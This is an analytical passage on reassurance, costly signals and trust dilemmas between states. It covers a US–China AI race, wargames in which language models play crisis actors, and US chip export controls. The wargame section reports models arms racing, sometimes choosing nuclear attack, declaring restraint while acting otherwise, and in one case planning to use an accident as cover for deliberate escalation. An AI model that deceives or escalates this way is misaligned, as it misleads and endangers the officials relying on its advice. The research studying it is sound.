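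| Outcome | Value to a fearful state (stag hunt) | Value to an opportunist (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 2 |
| It arms, the other does not | 2 | 3 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
| The other arms, it does not | 0 | 0 |

The opportunist and the fearful state differ only in their top two payoffs, but this changes each state's best choice. An opportunist gains a point by arming, whatever its rival does. A fearful state should arm only if its rival does.

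Suppose a fearful state does not know its rival's motive. It expects a fearful rival to show restraint and an opportunist to arm, and it puts the chance that the rival is fearful at *p*. Restraint is then worth 3*p* to the state, and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so it should hold back only if *p* is at least 1/2. If *p* is 0.3, restraint is worth 0.9 and arming 1.3, so the state arms. Two fearful states that hold this estimate of each other will both arm, although both would prefer that neither did.

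In practice the observer may need more confidence than this, because a fearful rival has its own doubts. If that rival would hold back only 80 percent of the time, the observer needs *p* to be at least 0.625.

### What an arms cut reveals

Now suppose the rival cuts its forces enough to weaken itself before the observer decides. Fearful states do this with probability 0.8 and opportunists with probability 0.2. Out of 100 possible rivals, 30 are fearful and 70 are opportunists, so 24 fearful states and 14 opportunists cut their forces. A rival that does so is therefore fearful with probability 24/38, or about 0.63. This is above 1/2, so the observer should now hold back.

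The result changes if opportunists expect to grow stronger, because they then have a reason to look harmless until they can take more. If they copy the cut with probability 0.6, 42 opportunists cut along with the 24 fearful states, and the observer's estimate that a state making the cut is fearful rises only to 0.36.

| | Estimate after a cut | Estimate after no cut |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunists copy with probability 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
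| Opportunists copy with probability 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The fearful state makes the same sacrifice in both cases, but in the second it reassures no one. The cut persuades the observer only if fewer than about 34 percent of opportunists would have made it. Two officials who agree about what the rival did can therefore disagree about what it means, because they disagree about what a hostile government would have done.

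### Small steps and the end of the Cold War

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, a way for enemies to start reducing tension despite deep distrust. One state announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries them out without first bargaining for anything in return. It invites a response and takes larger steps if the other side does respond, while keeping enough force to defend itself. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) notes in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* that Lebow and Stein's work on reassurance echoes this plan.

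Small steps toward cooperation are safe, but an opportunist can also take them without giving up much. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) argues that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. This is plausible because both kinds of state suffer if a rival exploits their restraint, but only an opportunist also gives up the gains it wants from exploiting the rival.

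Kydd models this as a game with two rounds, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Both states choose between restraint and arming, see what the other did, and choose again. The values in the first round are multiplied by a number, *s*, so that the first round can matter less or more than the second. Each state puts the chance that the other is fearful at *t*. With the values in the first table above, the right size for the first step follows from two comparisons:

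- An opportunist that fakes restraint in the first round loses *s*. If its rival is fearful, it can exploit that rival's trust in the second round and get 3 instead of 1, so faking is worth 2*t*. It won't fake if *s* is greater than 2*t*.
- A fearful state that shows restraint gains *s* if the other is fearful and loses *s* if it is not. Restraint also earns it a fearful rival's trust, worth 3 instead of 1 in the second round. It will take the risk as long as *s* is no greater than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

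If trust (*t*) is 0.3, the first step should matter between 0.6 and 1.5 times as much as the second. Some suitable step exists however low the trust, and Kydd uses this result to argue against "offensive realists", who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. But at a *t* of 0.1 the range is only 0.20 to 0.25, and no government can measure the stakes of a troop withdrawal that precisely. Osgood was right that very distrustful states should start small, but they could easily choose a step too small to reassure the other side or too large to be worth the risk.

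Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play this game for money. The players knew the odds that their partner was "benign" (fearful) or "hostile" (opportunistic), and the researchers varied both those odds and the stakes of the first round. Kydd's mechanism operated, in that benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the first-round cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

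However, players cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. When they had only a one-in-three chance of facing a benign partner, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Kydd had expected that initial distrust would not matter if the first step was the right size. Students playing for a dollar a round differ from governments, but the experiment was designed to be an easy test for the theory, and real leaders do not know the odds they face.

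Kydd's historical case is the end of the Cold War. American leaders would gain from cooperating with Mikhail Gorbachev if his aims were new, but cooperation could weaken the United States if he meant to exploit it. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for a matching American cut. On Kydd's account, he won cooperation only through sacrifices such as this cut and the withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. A government planning to expand would have been reluctant to give up those positions. *Power, interests and trust* (Forsberg 1999) also argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust.

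Economic weakness could also explain Gorbachev's military cuts. An opportunist that could no longer afford its army might have made them too, which would make them weaker evidence of good intentions. But a declining state has less to gain from pretending to have good intentions, since it can't expect to exploit its rival from a stronger position later. Gorbachev's success is therefore an encouraging precedent for a weakening power, but a less useful guide to rivals that both expect a new technology to make them stronger.

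### Four kinds of costly signal

In 1997 Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover whatever it does later. It ties its hands when it makes a commitment that costs nothing to keep but would be painful to break, such as a public vow that voters would remember.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies these signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether the final cost depends on what the state does next, which gives four types. Quek writes mainly about threats, so the promises in this table are illustrations.

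| Signal | Who pays what, and when | In a threat | In a promise of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | Building a base in an ally's country | Scrapping tanks |
| Tied hands | The state pays later, but only if it breaks its word | Vowing in public to fight | Pledging in public not to deploy a weapon |
| Installment cost | The state pays later, whatever it does | Running the base year after year | Funding foreign inspectors year after year |
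| Reducible cost | The state pays now and recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Building bomb shelters | Converting an arms factory to civilian goods |

Most real signals work in more than one way. During the Cuban missile crisis, the naval blockade could have drained American money and exposed the United States to risk for months. President Kennedy also evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo. This reduced what he stood to lose in a war, without improving his chances of winning it, and so made his threat to fight more believable.

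Quek tested how people respond to such costs by asking 1,707 American adults to judge a fictional country's threat to go to war over territory. He described the cost of the signal as 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. All four kinds of cost made the threat more credible at 10, but only reducible costs also did so at 2. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that sunk costs and tied hands also influenced how members of Israel's parliament judged resolve. Both studies measured whether people thought a country would fight, so it remains open whether the same costs would convince anyone that a country is peaceful.

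A costly signal doesn't even prove resolve. In Fearon's models, where a signal either sinks costs or ties hands, leaders never bluff. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible when a state mobilises its army, because mobilisation does both. The state has to pay for it whatever happens, and a mobilised army is more likely to win if war comes.

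### When a threat needs an assurance

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, find that threats are useful in most crises and that assurances are necessary only in some. An example with invented numbers shows why. Two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost it 20, so fighting is worth 30 to each. Any division that gives each more than 30 is better for both than war. If one state can convince the other that it will fight unless it gets at least 45, it gets a better deal within that range.

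Neither side needs to give an assurance if they can reach such a deal without one. They cannot do so in two situations. One is when a compromise has little value, as when dividing a holy city would ruin it for both sides. If half the city is worth only 20 to each, both would rather fight for all of it. An assurance can help here by lowering the minimum one side would accept.

In the other situation, a concession changes the balance of power. Suppose that handing over half the territory would raise the rival's chance of winning a later war to 0.8. Fighting would then be worth nothing to the state that had conceded, and the rival could demand the rest. Fighting now is worth 30 to that state, so it does better to fight than to concede unless it thinks the rival is at least 60 percent likely to stop at half.

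Kydd and McManus apply their model to the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia that Hitler demanded in 1938. The region contained Czechoslovakia's main fortifications, so giving it up left the rest of the country much harder to defend. Hitler said it was his last territorial demand in Europe. Britain and France accepted the transfer, and in March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Hitler's false assurance had helped him gain, without a war, the territory that made this next move easier.

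Assurances in this model work because leaders face penalties at home for breaking their public promises. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, doubt that such penalties are strong enough to rely on, and look instead at a state's power and its record of restraint. Power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises less so, because a strong state can always make further demands. They argue that this helps explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker states.

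Cebul and colleagues tested the argument in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each played an adviser in a crisis set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu (or Senkaku) Islands, which Japan administers. Some were randomly assigned to read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

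| Average effect on respondents | China is stronger | China kept its earlier deal |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that China will carry out its threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | about 0 |
| Belief that China will leave US forces alone if the United States gives in (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist the demand (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

As the theory predicts, Chinese strength made the threat more credible and the assurance less credible. The first effect was larger, so on balance strength made respondents more willing to give in. Cebul and colleagues suggest that strength could have the opposite net effect when a state's threats are already fully believable. A record of restraint made the assurance more credible without weakening the threat. All these effects were modest and explained only a small part of the variation among respondents. Members of the public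 reading about a distant island dispute may think less about future demands than officials would.

Pauly calls the problem of being frightening and reassuring at the same time the assurance dilemma. Its difficulty depends on the kind of threat. A government can spare a country from bombing by doing nothing, but it must act to lift sanctions already in force, and the target may doubt that it will.

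One demand can also undermine another. American deterrence implies that North Korea will be safe if it does not attack, but threatening to hurt it unless it gives up its nuclear weapons contradicts this. Pauly therefore advises the United States and South Korea to stop mentioning denuclearisation for now and concentrate on deterrence and limited arms control. His advice has a drawback because, as he acknowledges, the North Korean arsenal is illegal and damages global efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

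Broken promises make later ones harder to believe, but they don't always end diplomacy. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in 2003, and Western governments intervened against its ruler in 2011. North Korea cites Libya as a reason to keep its weapons. Iran still made a nuclear agreement in 2015. According to Pauly, an American offer in 2013 to let Iran enrich some uranium helped speed up the talks, partly because it showed that Washington wanted a deal. Iran refused to make another deal only after the United States had abandoned the 2015 agreement.

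### Why restraint is harder to prove than resolve

Scholars accept that a state can show it is willing to fight, but they still disagree about whether it can show that it is peaceful. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, thinks that peaceful intent is indeed harder to show, partly because of shifts in power. A rising state with hostile aims has a strong reason to behave well until it is stronger, which is why opportunists copied the arms cut so often in the second case above. In the early 2000s, China had done little to challenge the international order, but American observers knew that a hostile China would probably have behaved the same way, since good behaviour helped it keep growing.

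Rising power has the opposite effect on threats. A state that expects to be stronger later can wait, so it has little reason to bluff. If it stands firm anyway, its rival can expect it to be even firmer in future.

Honest states also give up more to signal reassurance than to signal resolve. An arms cut that would hamper an aggressor also leaves a peaceful state less safe, both from the rival it is trying to reassure and from others, whereas a state that intends to fight can at least use the weapons it buys to prove it. Voters make the difference larger because they are more likely to punish a leader for backing down from a threat than for withdrawing a concession to an enemy. Sadat could stake his position on his visit to Jerusalem partly because so many Egyptians opposed it, but few leaders will take such a risk.

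A state's behaviour can also leave its motives unclear. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect a desire for natural resources or a sense of national identity, neither of which matters much to the United States. They might instead be part of an attempt to dominate the region militarily or control its shipping, which would matter a great deal. A state with broad ambitions will claim to have narrow ones, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

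States that are openly bargaining have more reason to be honest about their priorities, because they want concessions on what they care about most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

Yoder may overstate how easily states can make threats credible. His argument relies heavily on the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down, but Quek cites a study of a dozen great-power crises that found little evidence that such damage was ever crucial. Slantchev's result also implies that a resolved state cannot always distinguish itself from a bluffer. And as Yoder recognises, his comparison depends on which signals scholars have thought of so far.

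Yoder does not conclude that reassurance is hopeless, and he mentions two ways an observer could learn more about a rising rival. The observer could contain the rival to a limited degree whatever it does, which would reduce the reward for pretending to be peaceful. Or the observer could withdraw from a region and see how the rival behaves with fewer constraints. But the first policy also punishes a rival that really is peaceful, and the second may lose the region.

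### An AI race as a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the stag hunt to a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, an AI system that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. Advocates of racing assume that the first state to build one would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own security first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument but think the same assumptions make racing a mistake.

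If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, states would have reason to attack a rival's project before it succeeded. If the system could defeat any army, losing control of it would be catastrophic, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it might gain enough power to end democracy in their own country.

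Both states should therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning, which makes the race a stag hunt, or what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back while the other races 0. A state with these preferences should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The observer that began at 0.3 would need no further reassurance. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

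The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it is worth only 3, the threshold goes back up to one in two. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint. A mild preference does leave the type of game unchanged, but it means that states need more trust to choose restraint.

Another of their examples implies a far higher threshold. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, an outcome it considers equally disastrous. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. One-in-nine confidence would be enough only if building carried an eight-in-nine chance of disaster. The dangers of war and of losing democracy would raise the risk of building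 above 10 percent, but Katzke and Futerman do not estimate by how much, and they take no position on the likelihood of losing control.

Their assumption about motives is just as important. They treat both governments as security seekers because advocates of racing describe an American project as defensive. A government that wanted dominance, or was confident it could control the system, might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma and race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who took this for American policy would have reason to doubt that the United States preferred mutual restraint.

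Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two governments might trust each other largely because each knew the other was rational. Yoder and Haynes's experiment makes this doubtful, since players who both preferred cooperation usually failed to achieve it when they began with little trust.

A decisive advantage would also make trust harder to build step by step. In Kydd's game, a state whose rival cheats in the first round can still protect itself in the second, but there might be no second round if a single hidden project could settle the contest. A state expecting such a leap in power would have a very strong reason to feign restraint until then.

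Katzke and Futerman reply that nobody could reliably hide a project of this size, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They admit this would change if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power. They also expect such a project to look different from civilian AI development. But companies already train general-purpose commercial models in very large data centres, and a satellite image of a data centre does not show what its owner is trying to build.

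## Wargames on crisis signals when AI systems take part

Military AI could make it harder for governments to read one another's signals in a crisis, such as troop movements, warnings or the withdrawal of ships. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that armed forces have barely begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems, so nobody can yet measure its effects there. Researchers have turned to wargames instead. Language models, programs that learn to answer questions from large amounts of text, now play many of them.

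### How AI could blur a signal

A signal takes time to work because the rival has to notice it, interpret it and decide whether to back down. Automated forces could leave only minutes for this. Some analysts fear "flash wars", and *Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. CNAS adds that governments that hand control to machines to keep up may also find the war harder to end.

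Delay has prevented disaster before. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted it and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer may trust the software too much to question it, a tendency called automation bias.

Governments may also doubt that anyone ordered what a machine did. If a drone fires on a patrol boat, the state that owns the drone may have intended the attack, a commander may have set its rules too loosely, or the software may have failed. Zatsepina (*Waltzing into uncertainty*, 2026) distinguishes accidental escalation, which comes from a malfunction or other unplanned event, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts on purpose but does not expect its rival to see the act as escalation. Inadvertent escalation can happen even when every system works as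 designed. Because a government can disguise a deliberate probe as a malfunction, its rival has reason to doubt that explanation even when it is true.

Uncrewed weapons also make some signals less risky to send. A warship in a disputed strait shows resolve partly because its government is risking sailors' lives. Sending a drone boat risks only money, so a government with little will to fight can send one, and its rival learns less from seeing it. On the other hand, a government that loses a drone has less reason to retaliate, because no one on board was killed.

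Some capabilities lose their value when a state displays them. Missiles work just as well after a parade, but a state that shows how its software tracks submarines helps its rival hide them. The software deters nobody if it is kept secret, and claiming to have it without offering proof is unconvincing because a state without it could make the same claim.

Software that analyses a rival may misread it. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train nuclear warning systems on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones. Zatsepina adds that governments may still be keeping past near-misses secret, so a system could learn from an incomplete record without its users knowing what is missing. James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, argues that AI advice will be destabilising because it replaces human empathy and intuition. Leaders need empathy to recognise that a threatening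 move may come from fear.

### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) used a RAND wargame to study conflict between forces with autonomous systems. They observe that deterrence used to consist largely of people trying to understand other people, and that AI adds new relationships. In an article on the game, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists three: people deter machines, machines deter people, and machines deter each other.

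A machine does not fear punishment. A threat can affect it only if its designers gave it a rule or goal that accounts for the threat, so a state may have to deter the people who set the machine's rules before the crisis begins. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. That claim seems too strong while people still choose which systems to deploy and what they may do.

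Wong and colleagues recommend studying past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake. They also want armed forces to check whether each new system, or new use of a system, could escalate a conflict. A single game can suggest such dangers but cannot show how often they would occur. Wong and colleagues call for games on further scenarios.

### Arms racing among language models

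Language models made it possible to repeat a game many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models govern eight invented countries, some of which wanted to change the world order and others to preserve it. On each of 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, from disarmament and trade talks to nuclear attack. A single model controlled all eight countries in each run, and each of the five models tested played ten runs from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

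Rivera and colleagues scored each day's actions, counting −2 for an action that reduced tension, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. Every model's average was above zero after the first turn, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. The average for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the calm scenario. Most of the increases between the start and end of the game were not statistically significant. The scores also depend heavily on the weights, since it takes six tension-reducing actions to cancel one non-violent escalation.

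The evidence of arms racing is stronger because it does not depend on the weights. Military capacity rose under every model in every scenario, although countries could disarm and would have gained political stability and influence by doing so. Nuclear attacks were rare, making up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in the calm scenario, and neither GPT-4 nor Anthropic's Claude 2.0 chose any. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time.

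The models' written reasons sometimes combined fear with ambition. GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, justified a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had acquired nuclear weapons, as a way to remove a threat and dominate the region. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models learned to escalate from scholarship that focuses more on how wars escalate than on how they de-escalate, but they did not test this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models.

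### Models compared with 214 experts

These simulations had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the same crisis to human players and AI systems. The 214 human players came from the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities, and formed 48 teams that advised the American president. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced a large number of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first set rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Each team then planned its next step against a China that sought either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

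GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams of players in the same crisis. Lamparth and colleagues compared how often the simulated and human teams chose each of 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference for 16 actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o, though this does not show that the rates were equal.

All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. After the misfire, all three were more likely to recommend a surge in defence production, which a frightened rival could see as preparation for war. Both the human teams and the models changed their choices according to China's posture, so the models responded to the rival's apparent aims.

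The models responded much less to who was supposed to be making the decision. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference. The simulated players also hardly argued with one another. Such a model would be a poor guide to how a particular foreign leader would react.

### Restraint and deception in simulated nuclear crises

Neither study separated what a player announced from what it did. *AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) did so in 21 simulated nuclear crises between two invented superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played against the other models and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the declared intention. The options ran from complete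 surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game randomly replaced some chosen actions with more violent ones, and only the side whose action had changed was told that it was an accident.

Declarations matched actions about 70 percent of the time. Claude's actions matched its declarations in 84 percent of its low-level moves, but at higher levels it often did more than it had announced. Its opponents had a record that showed this pattern but did not adjust to it.

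GPT-5.2 used conciliatory signals the most. When there was no deadline, it usually announced restraint and then practised it. Its opponents rated it highly credible but also took advantage of it, and it lost all four games without a deadline against other models. When it played a copy of itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one side slowly lost ground.

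GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it was about to lose at a deadline, and it won six of its eight games with a deadline against other models. In one of them, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of announcing more than it carried out. Right after this, GPT-5.2 ordered a broad nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne is unsure whether GPT-5.2 had used its reputation deliberately.

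Threats were little more effective than restraint. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those that involved actual nuclear use. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, appeared in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The accidents, which occurred in 86 percent of the games, show how machine errors can confuse a crisis. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents. In one case, Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation could serve as cover for a deliberate one, since the opponent did not know the first was an accident.

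Payne's rules explain some of these results. Each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, so the two sides had little shared interest for reassurance to appeal to, and the game was closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the stag hunt. By Payne's step-by-step account, each side saw the other's declaration only on the next turn, so a declaration could build a reputation but could not stop a move already under way. The briefing for one side described the opposing leader as erratic and dangerously willing to take risks, which made trust harder from the start.

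The models sometimes recognised a security dilemma. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated. In another game, it described a dangerous spiral but then escalated sharply, on the reasoning that backing down would encourage other rivals.

### What such games can show

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, mostly threats. The researchers asked each question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on 43 percent of the crisis questions. An official who asks once may therefore get advice that would change if the options were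 listed in a different order.

Changes to the question that seemed irrelevant also affected the models' recommendations. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although other countries faced identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues caution that different advice for different countries may be sensible. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three models recommend nuclear options more often.

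The language of a prompt and the instructions in it can both change what a model recommends. Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), gave nine models the last round of a game about a fictional resource, after nine scripted rounds of escalation. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and it could win by using them without fear of retaliation. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. In the earlier comparison with experts, the president's instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though they included avoiding escalation.

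None of the players in these games, human or AI, had anything real to lose. Human experts at least know what a war would mean for them, and Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Developers also replace models quickly, as Payne expected would happen to the ones he tested. The results are therefore better evidence of faults to test for than of how future systems will behave.

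Armed forces might use such systems only as advisers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of American commanders in Europe who feed a model data on Russian troop movements and ask it for ways to deter an attack. Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, but an official who makes the final choice may see only the options a model lists. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials could come to follow such advice with little thought. A game in which the model decides alone cannot show whether officials would catch its mistakes.

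### Could AI strengthen deterrence?

AI might also make crises safer by giving governments better information. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), writing about conflict in space for Sandia National Laboratories, argue that AI could strengthen deterrence by helping leaders assess threats faster and more accurately. Others whom Zatsepina cites think it could help leaders understand a rival's motives or practise for a crisis. She replies that these benefits depend on transparency and trust, which rivals lack. Her claim is too sweeping, because a state can benefit from a more reliable warning system whether or not its rival trusts it. But if the system can also find the rival's hidden missiles, it may frighten the rival, as American satellites did in 1961.

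Horowitz thinks a state's use of AI will depend on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state has less reason to take risks with automation. If so, a state could discourage dangerous automation by leaving its rival's retaliatory forces secure, which is a form of reassurance.

A second argument is that automation makes threats more believable. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an attack destroyed its leadership. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

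In the worked example from the first section, a new weapon gave a state a 0.6 chance of resisting an attack, and a fearful rival attacked because attacking was worth −12 and waiting −16. If automation made resistance certain, attacking would be worth −20, and even the fearful rival would wait. But the rival might also fear that the machine would strike by mistake. If automation raised its estimate of the chance of being attacked from 0.4 to 0.55, waiting would be worth −22, and it would attack. The case for delegated threats therefore depends on whether the rival believes that the machine will not strike unless the rival attacks.

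### Russian and Western ideas of deterrence

That belief is harder to create when two governments mean different things by deterrence. Zatsepina points out that the Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence relies mainly on the threat of a response, whereas the Russian idea includes acting first to limit what an opponent can do. It covers diplomacy, information campaigns, and conventional and nuclear weapons, in peace and in war. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy document also stresses keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

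A Western system might therefore classify a Russian move intended to hold NATO back as preparation for an attack. People make such mistakes without AI. Some Western analysts assumed that Russia wanted to exploit an advantage in low-yield nuclear weapons, but the military analysts Michael Kofman and Anya Fink found no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. Zatsepina fears that software built on the same assumptions would repeat the error faster and make it seem objective.

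Russian strategists also write about "reflexive control", or shaping what an opponent sees so that it reasons its way to the choice Russia wants. An automated analysis system could become a new target, because someone who knows what data it relies on can try to feed it misleading data.

Zatsepina bases her argument on Russian doctrine, officials' statements and earlier scholarship, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. The finding that models' advice varies with the country and the language makes her concern plausible, but it does not show that they misread Russian signals. A direct test would be to give two systems the same Russian move, with one briefed on Russian doctrine and the other on Western doctrine, and compare what each recommends.

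## The United States and China, 2022 to 2026

American officials say they restrict China's access to advanced chips and build autonomous weapons because China is preparing for a possible war over Taiwan. Chinese officials say they are modernising their forces because the United States wants to contain China. Each government describes itself as a fearful state and the other as an opportunistic one, and most of their actions are consistent with either description.

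### Chip export controls as a signal

Companies train large AI systems on specialised chips, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the best ones. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and many of the tools for making them, to China. The department said China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems and monitor its own citizens. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed the largest lead it could get. China accused the United States of abusing export controls to keep its technological dominance. In March 2023 the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, said that Western countries led by the United States were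 containing, encircling and suppressing China.

American policy has since moved in both directions.

| Date | American decision | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most advanced AI chips and many chip-making tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to chips Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which the Trump administration dropped in May | Tighter, then looser |
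| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15 percent of the revenue going to the US government | Looser |
| December 2025 | Sales of the more powerful H200 allowed, with the government taking 25 percent | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for shipping advanced chips to five other countries where Chinese firms could rent them | Tighter |

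A United States that feared Chinese weapons would have good reason to impose these controls, but so would one that wanted lasting dominance. A fearful government has to restrict chips for civilian uses too, because a seller cannot tell whether a chip will end up running a shopping site or a targeting system. Suppose a Chinese official thinks the two motives equally likely, and expects a fearful United States to restrict chips with probability 0.90 and one seeking dominance to do so with probability 0.95. Seeing the controls lowers the official's estimate that the United States is fearful from 0.50 to 0.49. An official who was already suspicious will feel confirmed, even though the controls are almost no evidence of either motive.

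The terms for lifting the controls would be stronger evidence of US motives. A government that mainly feared Chinese weapons should be willing to supply chips in exchange for reliable limits on their military use, if it could get them, while one that wanted dominance would refuse. The 2022 rule was an attempt to limit what China could do, regardless of how China behaved. It named no Chinese action that would end the controls, so it contained no coercive assurance.

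The later relaxations did not provide that assurance either, because Washington tied them to revenue and trade talks, not to Chinese military conduct. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Selling China only older chips keeps the American lead however China behaves. In the state-run Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan similarly concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks of AI jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

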